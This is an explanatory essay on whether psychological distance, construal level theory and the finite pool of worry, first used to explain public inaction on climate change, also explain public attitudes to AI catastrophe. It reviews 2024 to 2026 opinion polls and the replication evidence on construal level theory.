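# Psychological distance and the finite pool of worry: from climate change to AI risk

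## The climate explanations and what applying them to AI requires

In social psychology, psychological distance is how far an event feels from oneself, here and now. In the 2000s psychologists began using it, along with several other ideas about worry, to explain why people who call climate change a serious problem do so little about it. The same explanations seem likely to apply to AI catastrophe, meaning harm from artificial intelligence on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control, because nobody has lived through such an event and it is easy to imagine it as far in the future. Whether they do apply depends on exactly what they claim and how well they explain people's response to climate change.

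### The puzzle

The psychologist Elke Weber, then at Columbia University, wanted to know why citizens and officials worried so much less about global warming than climate scientists did. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, Weber (2006) argued that people protect themselves against a risk when they feel worried about it, and that knowing the figures is a poor substitute for worry. She drew on the common division of the mind into two systems. One is fast and associative, and turns signs of danger into fear or dread. The other is slow and applies rules that people have to learn, such as those of probability. When the two disagree, people usually act on the feeling. Someone with a phobia, for example, keeps avoiding the feared thing despite knowing that avoidance is pointless. Weber thought global warming was the opposite case, in which people can work out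 that they should be alarmed but don't feel alarmed.

Three years later, a task force of the American Psychological Association, with Weber among its eight members, covered the same subject at much greater length. *Psychology and Global Climate Change* (Swim, Clayton and colleagues, 2009) cited polls in which 75 to 80 percent of Americans called climate change an important issue but ranked it last in a list of 20. Many of the report's reasons for inaction have nothing to do with distance or worry, such as mistrust of scientists, habit, and the belief that one person's choices make no difference to a global problem. Others are external obstacles. For example, when a landlord pays to insulate a building, the tenants get the savings, and a family in a sprawling suburb cannot easily give up the car.

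Because of these outside obstacles, inaction alone is weak evidence for any particular psychological explanation. A person can feel that climate change is close and frightening and still drive to work.

### The explanations

The best known of them is psychological distance. Trope and Liberman (2010), in *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance*, treat the self in the here and now as a fixed reference point and distinguish four ways in which something can lie away from it:

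- temporal distance: how far in the future (or the past) an event seems to lie
- spatial distance: how far away it seems to happen
- social distance: how far the people affected seem from oneself
- hypothetical distance, also called likelihood distance: how unlikely or unreal the event seems

Climate change could be remote in all four respects at once. A person might expect it to arrive late in the century, in low-lying countries overseas, among strangers, and perhaps not to arrive at all. Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2012), in *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change*, credit the psychologist Taciano Milfont with pointing this out, and aim to examine the dimensions one by one. According to Trope and Liberman, the four are linked in people's minds, so a change in one can shift the others. In *Near-Far Summary*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson summarized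 this as a rule of thumb that thinking about near aspects of a thing brings other near aspects to mind, and likewise for far aspects.

Construal level, meaning how abstractly (at a high level) or concretely (at a low level) a person thinks about something, is the proposed link between distance and feeling. Trope and Liberman proposed in 2003 that people think about the distant future more abstractly than about the present, and in 2010 they extended the idea to all four kinds of distance. Weber drew on the 2003 version, contrasting coastal flooding 30 or 50 years from now, which people picture in general terms, with a hurricane due in town tomorrow, which they picture in detail. Detailed pictures evoke far more emotion than general ones, so people feel the immediate, concrete costs of cutting emissions much more strongly than the harm that the cuts would prevent.

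Weber preferred the construal account to hyperbolic discounting, an explanation that economists and psychologists often give. A discount rate is the percentage by which a future harm or benefit counts for less with each year of delay. Under hyperbolic discounting, the rate is high at first and then falls, so a delay from now until next year reduces perceived value far more than a delay from year five to year six. Weber thought this mostly restated the phenomenon, whereas construal was a possible cause.

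The construal account explains inaction in several steps. When an event feels distant, people think about it abstractly. Abstract thoughts stir little emotion, so people worry little and therefore do little. Any of these steps could fail. The first, from distance to abstraction, is open to doubt, and Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) ran four new tests of it in *Effects of psychological distance on mental abstraction*. Swim and colleagues were unsure of the step from abstraction to weak emotion, and added that it might not hold for environmental risks.

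Lack of direct experience is a separate explanation, though people often confuse it with distance. Weber based it on work she published with Ralph Hertwig and others in 2004 on the difference between learning about a risk from experience and from a statistical summary. Her example is a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. Some parents who read that number refuse the vaccine, while their doctor knows the same number but also remembers thousands of uneventful injections. People who learn from experience give recent events the most weight, and a rare event has usually not happened recently, so they tend to underrate it until it happens and then overrate it for a while. Since serious and noticeable harm from warming was still rare in many regions in 2006, Weber expected personal experience to leave most people there calm. Climate scientists, by contrast, had seen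 changes in the Arctic themselves and were also trained to trust statistics.

It would be natural to conclude that communicators should make climate change more frightening. Weber warned against doing this carelessly, and gave two reasons.

One explanation is the finite pool of worry, the hypothesis that concern is limited, so that more worry about one threat leaves less for others. Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer suggested a similar idea in 1991, and James Hansen, Sabine Marx and Weber applied it to climate in 2004, with farmers in Argentina. If the hypothesis is right, a campaign that raises worry about climate change also lowers worry about something else, and a recession or a war can lower worry about climate change. In a weaker version, the finite pool of attention, only what people notice is limited. A new threat would then replace the old one in conversation and the news, but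 people asked directly about the old threat would report being as worried as before. Weber presented the finite pool of worry as an observed regularity, but three years later the task force listed it among subjects that needed research.

Her other reason was single-action bias, her 1997 term for the tendency to take one step against a risk and then stop because that step has relieved the worry. She compared worry to a flag that goes up when something seems dangerous and comes down after any protective act, even if another act would have been more useful. A farmer worried about the climate might install irrigation and then never look into crop insurance. Single-action bias is one possible cause of negative spillover, in which a first action or policy makes a later one less likely or reduces support for it. Swim and colleagues describe other causes, such as people choosing token actions because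 they are easy, or buying an efficient car and then driving it further. These people do less for the climate than they might, but not necessarily because they felt less worried. To show single-action bias, a researcher has to show that people stopped acting because their first step relieved their worry.

### Three claims about AI

Research on how the public thinks about AI catastrophe is much younger than the climate research. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk, describes the literature on how people process information about AI risk as nascent. Some newer surveys touch on the climate explanations. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), for instance, asked people in Sweden when they expected various developments, including superintelligent AI that humans cannot control. Their answers are a measure of temporal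 distance, but they do not show how that distance affects concern.

To carry the distance explanation from climate change to AI, one has to establish three things:

1. People see AI catastrophe as distant.
2. Seeing a risk as distant causes lower concern or less action.
3. The cause works the same way for AI as it does for climate change.

Either of these claims could be true without the other. People might regard AI catastrophe as remote and be just as alarmed as if it felt close. Or distance may dampen concern in general while hardly anyone sees this particular risk as distant, in which case low concern must have another cause. Climate researchers have run into both problems. Anne van Valkengoed, an environmental psychologist at the University of Groningen, told Grist, a climate news site, that most people already think climate change is happening now. She and her colleagues also question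 whether messages that make it feel closer do much to change behavior.

Theory does not settle the causal claim either. Spence and colleagues point out that, under construal level theory, distance can also encourage action. People who think about something from afar tend to choose in line with their core values because they are less caught up in the details of the moment. For someone who cares about the environment, that could mean doing more. Goal-setting theory, which Edwin Locke and Gary Latham developed, suggests that closeness helps, because people do more when their goals are specific and concrete, and concreteness goes with closeness. The common advice to bring climate change closer to home assumes that the second effect is stronger.

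Studies also define and measure psychological distance inconsistently, according to *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), a report on a randomized test of climate messages. This problem is worse for AI. A flood can happen far away, but human extinction would happen everywhere, and it is hard to say who its socially distant victims would be. For the most extreme outcomes, then, time and likelihood are probably the dimensions that matter.

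They are also the dimensions on which AI differs most from climate change. Many forecasters expect an AI catastrophe, if one happens, to come sooner than the worst effects of warming. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. If timelines are short, a catastrophe may fall well within the lifetimes of the people who are thought to discount it. Those people may still feel that it is far off, but that feeling would look more like a mistake than it does for climate change. If people accept a short timeline and remain unmoved, however, temporal distance cannot be the reason.

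Experts also agree less about whether AI catastrophe will happen than climate scientists do about human-caused warming. Doubt that the climate is changing at all contradicts the evidence, so psychologists could treat it as something to explain. Doubt about AI catastrophe may reflect a real dispute among experts. A questionnaire would record both as hypothetical distance, but it might be wrong to try to reduce doubt about AI catastrophe by making it feel more vivid.

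The other explanations need the same kind of argument. Applying the finite pool of worry to AI requires showing that worry about AI and worry about other threats draw on the same limited supply. Applying single-action bias requires identifying a first step that people take against AI risk and showing that the relief it brings stops them from taking another.

### Correlation, experiment and effect size

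A good survey is enough to show that people see a risk as distant, but showing that distance causes low concern takes stronger evidence, and much of the climate evidence is correlational. Spence and colleagues, for example, used interviews with 1,822 people across Britain in early 2010 to examine whether those who felt climate change was closer were also more concerned about it. Such a correlation could arise because distance reduces concern, because worried people read more about floods in their own region and so come to see climate change as closer, or because political outlook drives both. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, a study of hikers affected by wildfires on the Pacific Crest Trail, relays the warning that even a solid correlation does not guarantee that reducing distance will lead people to act.

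An experiment avoids the problem by assigning people at random. For example, half the participants might read about flooding in their own town and half about flooding on another continent. Politics and prior worry should then balance out between the groups, so a later difference in concern must come from the text or from chance, which statistical tests are meant to rule out. But a story about a local flood may seem more severe as well as closer, and then nobody can tell which caused the difference. The story may also fail to change how distant the threat feels, in which case the experiment doesn't test distance. And the intentions participants report just after reading may not last the week.

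Researchers report results from the two kinds of study on different scales. They usually report correlations as r, which runs from -1 to 1. Suppose 200 people rate how distant climate change feels and how worried they are, and r is -0.30. People who see climate change as more distant tend to be less worried, but with many exceptions. Squaring r gives 0.09, so differences in felt distance go along with about 9 percent of the variation in worry. An r of 0 would mean there was no straight-line relationship, and an r of -1 would mean one rating predicted the other exactly.

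The usual measure of an effect in experiments is d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. Suppose readers of the local story average 5.5 on a ten-point worry scale, readers of the foreign story average 5.0, and the standard deviation in each group is 2. Then d is 0.5 divided by 2, or 0.25. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 60 percent of the people who read the local story are more worried than the average reader of the foreign one, compared with 50 percent if the choice of story made no difference.

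By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For r, the same labels apply to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. For two groups of equal size, d = 2r/√(1 − r²), so an r of 0.10 is equivalent to a d of about 0.20.

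## How worried the public is about AI

Psychological distance and the finite pool of worry are explanations of low concern, so there has to be some low concern for them to explain. In autumn 2026 it was not obvious that there was any. In a poll of September 30, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Yet when the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, asked American voters that same week what mattered to their vote, AI came 11th out of 16 issues. Whether this counts as complacency depends on what one means by concern, and pollsters measure at least four different things:

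- worry: how concerned people say they are when a pollster raises the subject
- judged probability: how likely they think a catastrophe is
- priority: where the subject ranks among national problems
- willingness to act: what they would support, do or pay to reduce the risk

A person can score high on one of these and low on another without contradiction. Someone might think extinction is unlikely, worry about it anyway because so much would be lost, and still choose a candidate based on gas prices.

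### Worry when asked

Pew Research Center has the longest trend, from asking whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned or more excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52 percent of 3,488 adults were more concerned in June 2026, up from 37 percent in 2021, and 9 percent were more excited. Most of the increase among people aged 30 and over came in the first two years, while concern among younger adults is still rising and has reached 55 percent.

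Much of this worry is about jobs and everyday life rather than catastrophe. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) describes a Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026. Fifty-five percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from a year earlier. Seventy percent thought it would reduce job opportunities, and nearly two-thirds thought it would make education worse.

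Polls also find widespread worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of the 2,051 adults YouGov interviewed on September 16–18 had this worry, but even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Quinnipiac also found more worry about people using AI to cause harm than about AI acting on its own.

These September figures may be unusually high. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a warning that AI could wipe out humanity, and the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 69 percent had followed the news of those calls, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. But the worry predates these events. In October 2025, 63 percent of 1,770 adults told YouGov that AI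 was somewhat or very likely to become too advanced for humans to control, according to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025).

### Judged probability

In the same YouGov poll, 53 percent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. More recent polls used different scales. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll conducted October 9–13, 2026, asked 2,545 adults to rate risks from the growth of AI. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction, compared with 73 percent for hacking of secure computer systems and 65 percent for the loss of many jobs.

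A poll by the research firm Public First for Politico, conducted on September 13–15, offered a finer scale of answers. Of 2,064 American adults, 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Public First asked the same question in five other countries. Across all six, the combined share for these three answers ranged from 55 to 65 percent, with the United States at 63 percent, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Between 22 and 33 percent in each country thought the risk was very low or saw none.

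It is hard to turn any of this into a probability, since a "moderate risk" could mean 2 percent to one person and 40 percent to another. Rethink Priorities, a research organization that advises funders, had earlier asked Americans to estimate the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median estimate was about 15 percent, although the most common answer was around 1 percent.

Many of these opinions are probably loosely held. In the 2025 YouGov poll, 61 percent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, while 63 percent thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. If everyone answered both questions, at least 24 percent called both outcomes likely. These answers are hard to reconcile, though not strictly contradictory, and the overlap suggests that some people agree with whatever statement they are shown. This is a reason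 to be cautious about the 17 percent who are almost certain that humanity is doomed.

### What people think of without a prompt

Asking people about AI makes them think of it. To avoid this, a Rethink Priorities survey of 1,452 British adults, run from July 31 to August 2, 2024, asked what was "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years" and left three blank spaces for answers. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and researchers checked its work and weighted the results to match the British adult population. YouGov had asked a similar question in Britain in 2023, but had people choose up to three causes from a list.

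| Cause of extinction | No list, 2024 | From a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

When people had no list to choose from, about one in eleven mentioned AI, far fewer than mentioned events such as asteroid strikes. Most causes came up more often without a list, partly because nearly everyone filled in all three spaces, whereas YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two items on average. AI came up less often, as did nuclear weapons, though many people just wrote "war". When Rethink Priorities combined the war and weapons categories, the total was 75 percent.

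The researchers offered two speculative reasons for AI's low figure. People may rarely think of extinction from AI, although they find it plausible once someone mentions it. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly. AI is far from people's minds only in the first case.

The 9 percent figure also leaves out anyone who considered AI the fourth most likely cause, and naming a cause does not show how probable a person thinks it is. The figure also predates the events of 2026. By September of that year, nearly two-thirds of British adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to a Romanian account of the Politico poll, Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Some of the gap between that figure and 9 percent must come from the two years between them, but earlier American surveys showed a similar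 gap. When the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, asked Americans an open question, about 7 percent mentioned AI, even though the median American in the Rethink Priorities survey gave extinction from AI a 15 percent chance.

### Rank among other issues

Pew's survey of September 28 to October 4, 2026, asked about both AI and climate change. It sampled 5,062 adults, including 3,917 registered voters (Pew Research Center, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, 2026). Pew asked the voters how important each of 16 issues was to their vote in the November midterms. The economy was very important to 84 percent, AI to 44 percent, and environment and climate policy, which ranked 13th, to 41 percent (Pew Research Center, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026).

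The two totals are close, but the partisan gap is much wider for climate change than for AI. Climate was very important to 66 percent of voters who backed Democratic candidates and 15 percent of those who backed Republicans, ranking fifth among the former and 14th among the latter. For AI the figures were 54 and 34 percent. Climate ranks low overall largely because Republican voters care very little about it, whereas AI is a middling issue for Democrats and a fairly low one for Republicans. The floods and heat waves are equally far in the future for both groups, so distance can explain the climate gap only if politics also affects how far away those harms feel.

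Climate change also ranks low in other polls. It came last of 11 issues in Gallup's October 1–19 interviews with 1,057 registered voters, with 29 percent calling it extremely important, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*. It also came last in the polls that Swim and colleagues cited in 2009.

When Pew asked registered voters in July what they most wanted candidates to talk about, 29 percent gave an economic answer. Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026) lists the leading answers, down to those given by 4 percent of voters, and neither AI nor climate is among them. In the exit polls, voters who had to choose the most important issue from a list put the economy first and the state of democracy second, according to CBS News (2026).

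AI's rank in these election polls may understate how much people want the government to deal with it, because an issue can help someone choose between candidates only if the candidates seem to differ on it. In Pew's July survey, 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, compared with 24 percent on environment and climate policy. A voter who is very frightened of AI but sees no difference between the parties could truthfully say that it isn't very important to their vote.

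### Willingness to act

Large majorities do want the government to act on AI. In an AP-NORC poll of October 2026, about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Two-thirds of respondents in the ABC poll thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI.

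Support is weaker for stronger measures and depends on how the question is worded. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be good and 13 percent thought it would be bad. When Public First asked Americans to choose between pausing development to reduce the risks and continuing it for the benefits, 48 percent chose pausing and 31 percent chose continuing. Very few of YouGov's September respondents wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China, which would be hard to do during a slowdown unless China slowed down too.

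All of these questions are about what governments and companies should do, and none involves a sacrifice by the person answering. They are comparable to asking whether the government should do more about climate change, which is much easier to agree to than a higher electricity bill. The Reuters/Ipsos poll did include a trade-off, and 73 percent thought it more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of the rest of the world. But that meant giving up national standing, which most people would not feel in their own budget.

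Data centers are the one AI issue on which many Americans seem ready to act. In the ABC poll, 72 percent opposed a new one in their community, and AI data centers were a major factor for over half of midterm voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Some opponents may even be willing to forgo local tax revenue, since more people in earlier CBS polling expected a data center to help it than to hurt it. But this opposition is poor evidence of action against catastrophe, because the main reasons opponents gave Quinnipiac in March were electricity costs, water use and noise.

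Some worried people may also think there is nothing useful they can do. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up the *Terminator* films when the Associated Press interviewed him about AI, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

### Underreaction compared with what?

Calling the public's response an underreaction requires a standard for how concerned people should be. For global warming, Weber used the opinion of climate scientists, who were much more worried than the public.

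The same comparison for AI gives the opposite result, at least in surveys from 2024. Judged against expert opinion, the public was overreacting. In Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 35 percent of American adults thought AI was likely to cause major harm to humans within 20 years, compared with 20 percent of AI experts. Such harm was considered unlikely by 18 percent of the public and 46 percent of the experts.

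It is a shaky standard because people who build AI are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects on society, "major harm" covers much besides extinction, and expert opinion may have shifted since 2024. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. If he is right, 11th place looks far too low.

Agreeing on the probability of harm from AI would only partly settle how worried the public should be. We can check the public's estimate of the risk against a good forecast, but deciding where AI should rank also requires comparing it with health care and the cost of living, and asking what more public attention would achieve. How much a person should do depends on what they would have to give up and whether it would help. Giving AI low priority could be a reasonable use of limited attention even if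 the danger is large.

Several rival explanations would also predict high worry with low priority. Karlyn Bowman, who has studied public opinion since the 1970s, gave one when a reporter asked why voters cared so much more about inflation than about the national debt. "Price levels/increases are immediate. We all feel them," she told Rowland (2026), in *Poll*, whereas the debt is more abstract. Her answer is close to the distance explanation and would also apply to AI catastrophe.

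Other worries might also be crowding out worry about AI. The share of Americans who were very concerned about gas and energy prices rose from 43 percent in January 2026, before the war with Iran, to 74 percent in October, according to Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026). Half were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. Or the worry about AI may be shallow, something people report when asked and then forget. Or people may be sincerely worried but see nobody to vote for.

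A single poll cannot separate these explanations, but they make different predictions. If distance is responsible, people who expect a catastrophe within five years should give AI a higher priority than equally worried people who expect it in fifty. If other worries are crowding AI out, it should move up the list when gas gets cheaper. And if voters see no difference between the parties on AI, it should rise in priority once one party takes a clear position, even if the danger feels no closer.

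## Whether distance makes people think abstractly

The idea that people worry little about some risks because they seem distant rests on construal level theory, according to which people think more abstractly about anything that seems far away. The psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope published the first tests in 1998, and for nearly two decades the evidence looked strong. Larger and stricter studies have since found much smaller effects, some close to zero, and the largest of these studies is now in dispute.

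### From distance to abstraction

*The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues, 2015) explains abstraction using the example of a piece of pie. Someone thinking at a low level of construal has in mind a homemade blueberry pie with a lattice crust, while the same person thinking at a high level has in mind a dessert. The high-level version keeps only what matters most about the thing.

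Distance should make people think more abstractly because general descriptions are more likely to still apply when circumstances change. People almost anywhere can follow a request to play some music, even if they don't own CDs. Someone planning a party for next year doesn't know what equipment will be in the room, so it makes sense to plan for music and leave the details until later.

An action's purpose is a high-level feature and the steps for carrying it out are low-level ones, so the theory predicts that people will think about a distant action more in terms of why they would do it than how. It also predicts that they will give more weight to the action's desirability (how good the result would be) and less to its feasibility (how easy it is to do). Soderberg and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment in which Todorov, Goren and Trope asked people how willing they were to sign up for various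 promotional campaigns. As the campaigns became less likely to happen, people grew more willing to join the attractive ones and less willing to join the convenient ones.

This implies that people will see clearly why preventing a distant danger matters but think little about what prevention would involve. They would not be indifferent, and as Spence and colleagues noted, thinking this way could even encourage action.

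### Near and far modes

Robin Hanson condensed the theory into a contrast between two modes of thought, near and far, to explain how people think about the future. In near mode, people notice incidental details and think about practical, low-risk acts and local concerns. In far mode, they think in broad categories, care about ideals and symbols, and predict with more confidence. His rule of thumb is that an event remote in time also tends to seem hypothetical and global, and that people will treat it as a matter of principle.

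AI catastrophe has several far features. If Hanson is right, most people would picture it in outline, as machines turning on humanity, with little idea of how that would happen. They would still hold confident opinions about it, based more on their general values than on facts about particular AI models. They would support AI safety in principle but lose interest when a specific policy has drawbacks. A person who expects the catastrophe in three years would think about it more practically than someone who expects it in fifty.

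The polls show a similar gap between worry and priority, but distance is only one possible explanation. People may also be vague about AI catastrophe because nobody can describe it in detail. Even someone who expected it next spring would have trouble picturing it. Hanson's version, like the original theory, therefore needs evidence that distance itself makes people think more abstractly.

### The questionnaire

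Most of that evidence comes from the Behavior Identification Form, which Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner published in 1989 to measure differences between people. It lists 25 everyday activities and gives two descriptions of each, and people pick the one they prefer. For "locking a door", the choices are:

- putting a key in the lock (concrete, or how)
- securing the house (abstract, or why)

The score is the number of abstract descriptions a person picks. In 1998, Liberman and Trope gave 19 of the items to 32 people and asked them to imagine doing the activities either tomorrow or next year. The next-year group picked more abstract descriptions, a large effect (d = 0.92). In 2006, Kentaro Fujita and colleagues asked 68 students in New York to imagine moving into an apartment either 3 miles away or near Los Angeles. Those who imagined the distant apartment picked more abstract descriptions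 (d = 0.55).

Neither study measured the effect precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of effect sizes compatible with the data, ran from 0.18 to 1.66 for the first study and from 0.06 to 1.03 for the second. If journals mainly publish statistically significant results, the published effects from small studies will also be too big on average, because small studies reach significance only when the observed difference is large.

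### The published evidence

Soderberg and colleagues combined 267 experiments from 106 papers and found that psychological distance had a reliable, medium-sized effect on both abstraction and the judgments that are supposed to follow from it. The estimated effect of temporal distance on abstraction was about d = 0.50. The effect appeared across different researchers and settings, so it did not seem to depend on a few sympathetic labs.

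A meta-analysis of this kind can't remove a bias shared across the literature, though. In a 2024 preprint, Maier and colleagues reanalyzed the same data with newer methods that correct for unpublished failures, and estimated that the direct effect of distance on abstraction was near zero. They also found far more positive results than studies of that size should have produced, even if the effect were real.

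The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack had reached a similar conclusion in 2022, in Replication Index's *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit*. From 3,970 test statistics in 200 articles, he estimated that only about 14 percent of the tests researchers had run should have come out significant. In Trope's own articles, 74 percent of the reported tests were significant. The method is rough, and Schimmack acknowledged that many of the tests had nothing to do with the theory. He also predicted that a large replication then in preparation would find effects below d = 0.2.

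Alison Ledgerwood, who co-wrote the 2015 meta-analysis, came to doubt its estimate as well. In *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood say the estimate is probably too high and report a new test. They preregistered it, which means they published their analysis plan in advance so that they could not choose a flattering analysis afterwards. Students at the University of California, Davis, selected the date one day or one year ahead, spent a minute imagining their lives at that time, and then filled in the questionnaire. Among the 485 who remained after planned exclusions, the one-day group chose an average of 12.6 abstract descriptions out of 25 and the one-year group chose 13.9 (d = 0.28, interval 0.10 to 0.46).

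This is probably the best single result in the theory's favor, and it is less than a third the size of the 1998 effect. Other results are worse for the theory. Sánchez and colleagues list an unpublished 2009 study of 897 people in which the more distant group gave slightly less abstract answers. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) repeated two experiments on likelihood, with 115 and 120 people instead of the original 20 and 34, and found no effect either time. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory*, a 2025 conference presentation, covers 20 published studies, picked at random and each rerun with 2.5 times as many participants as the original. Nineteen failed to replicate, and the average effect was below r = 0.10, or a d of about 0.2.

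### The 2026 replication

The replication that Schimmack had in mind appeared in a journal in 2026. Calderon and colleagues recruited 78 labs, which tested 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Each participant took part in one of four experiments, one for each kind of distance, and was randomly assigned to the near or the far version.

The experiments on time and space closely followed the 1998 and 2006 studies. No suitable originals existed for social distance and likelihood, so the researchers adapted the same designs. For social distance, participants imagined the activities being done by someone like themselves or by someone who differed in age, sex, education and interests. A 24-year-old British woman, for example, might imagine either Hannah, 26, with whom she had a lot in common, or Paul, 44, with whom she had little. For likelihood, participants imagined helping a friend who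 would move only if he got a new job, which he thought was either 95 or 5 percent likely.

| Distance | Near and far versions | Original d | Replication d (95% interval) | d adjusted for positive wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | tomorrow, next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) | 0.12 |
| Spatial | home city, distant city | 0.55 | 0.04 (-0.03 to 0.11) | 0.03 |
| Social | similar person, dissimilar person | none | -0.27 (-0.34 to -0.19) | 0.006 |
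| Likelihood | 95% chance, 5% chance | none | 0.03 (-0.05 to 0.11) | 0.03 |

Only temporal distance had a detectable effect in the predicted direction, and it was tiny. People who imagined the activities happening next year chose, on average, about 0.3 more abstract descriptions out of 19. Five of the 19 items shifted in the predicted direction and five in the opposite direction.

A flaw in the questionnaire explains the social result, which looks like strong evidence against the theory. Before the study began, a reviewer pointed out that the abstract descriptions often sound nicer. "Showing friendliness", for instance, is more flattering than "saying hello". Separate groups of raters confirmed this, and participants preferred the nicer descriptions for people who resembled them. When the researchers adjusted for how positive each answer sounded, the social effect vanished and the temporal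 effect rose slightly, to 0.12.

The older experiments were too small to reliably detect an effect as small as d = 0.08. Their median sample was 70 people, and a researcher would need about 4,900 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If the true effect is anywhere near that small, most of the earlier positive results must have come from chance, selective reporting or something else about the procedure.

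### The dispute

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, one of the commentaries the journal published, defends the theory and attributes the failed replication to problems with how it was carried out. According to the commentary, many participants were inattentive or were not native speakers of the test language, some translations lost the intended meaning, and the distance instructions were confusing or weak, or also changed how positive things sounded. It also reports a reanalysis of some of the replication data and a new study, both of which show an effect of temporal distance.

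Inattention doesn't seem to explain much. About 17 percent of participants, and 21.5 percent in the temporal experiment, could not correctly say afterwards what they had been asked to imagine. Excluding them hardly changed the results. The temporal effect stayed at 0.08, although its interval now just included zero. However, this check would miss people who remembered the words "next year" but clicked through the items without thinking.

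The data also count against the complaint about translation. Each lab that needed a translation had a second person translate it back into English as a check, and Calderon and colleagues found no sign that the effects differed by language. If bad translations had hidden a real effect, the effect should have been clearer where people read the English original. Students working in a second language could still have weakened the results within a lab.

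The objection about weak instructions is more serious. The researchers did test whether the instructions conveyed distance, and people rated next year as much further away than tomorrow (d = 0.98). But these people had taken part in one of the other three experiments and had just read a definition of temporal distance. Their ratings don't show that someone halfway through a list of chores still had next year in mind. The minute of imagining that Sánchez and colleagues required may have been more effective.

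However, a weak instruction would not explain the original result, since Liberman and Trope used nearly the same instruction and reported an effect more than ten times as large. Their participants first described seven activities in their own words, which might matter. The replication team dropped this task because reviewers advised it and because so much text would have been impractical to analyze. Writing the descriptions may have made the distance more vivid, but nobody has shown that it did.

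*Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, another commentary, also raises problems of design and measurement but does not treat the replication as decisive evidence for or against the theory. It discusses how psychologists should revise a theory as evidence accumulates. Calderon and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to either commentary.

The two sides may be closer on temporal distance than they appear. The replication's results are consistent with an effect of up to 0.16, and the Davis experiment's with one as small as 0.10, so a true effect in between would fit both. That would support a much narrower theory than Trope and Liberman's, which holds that all four kinds of distance work in the same way. The large replication and both of the 2020 experiments found no effect of likelihood, the kind of distance that matters particularly for AI catastrophe because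 many people doubt that it will happen at all.

None of these experiments tested the distances at issue in forecasts about AI. Tomorrow and next year are both soon compared with a catastrophe in 2060, and Soderberg and colleagues found that the size of the gap in time affected the results. The questionnaire also measures only one aspect of abstraction, the choice between why and how. It can detect changes in that aspect, since scores differ strongly when researchers directly tell people to think abstractly or concretely (d = 1.42). But it can't show whether distance affects other aspects, such as whether people use broader categories.

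### Distance without abstraction

The weak link between distance and abstraction limits how much of people's low concern the theory can explain. In the simplest model, the effect of distance on worry through abstraction is the effect of distance on abstraction multiplied by the effect of abstraction on worry. Suppose that worry fell by half a standard deviation for each standard deviation of added abstraction, which would be a strong relationship. Moving an event from tomorrow to next year would then lower worry by 0.04 standard deviations using the replication's figure of 0.08, or by 0.14 using the 0.28 from Davis.

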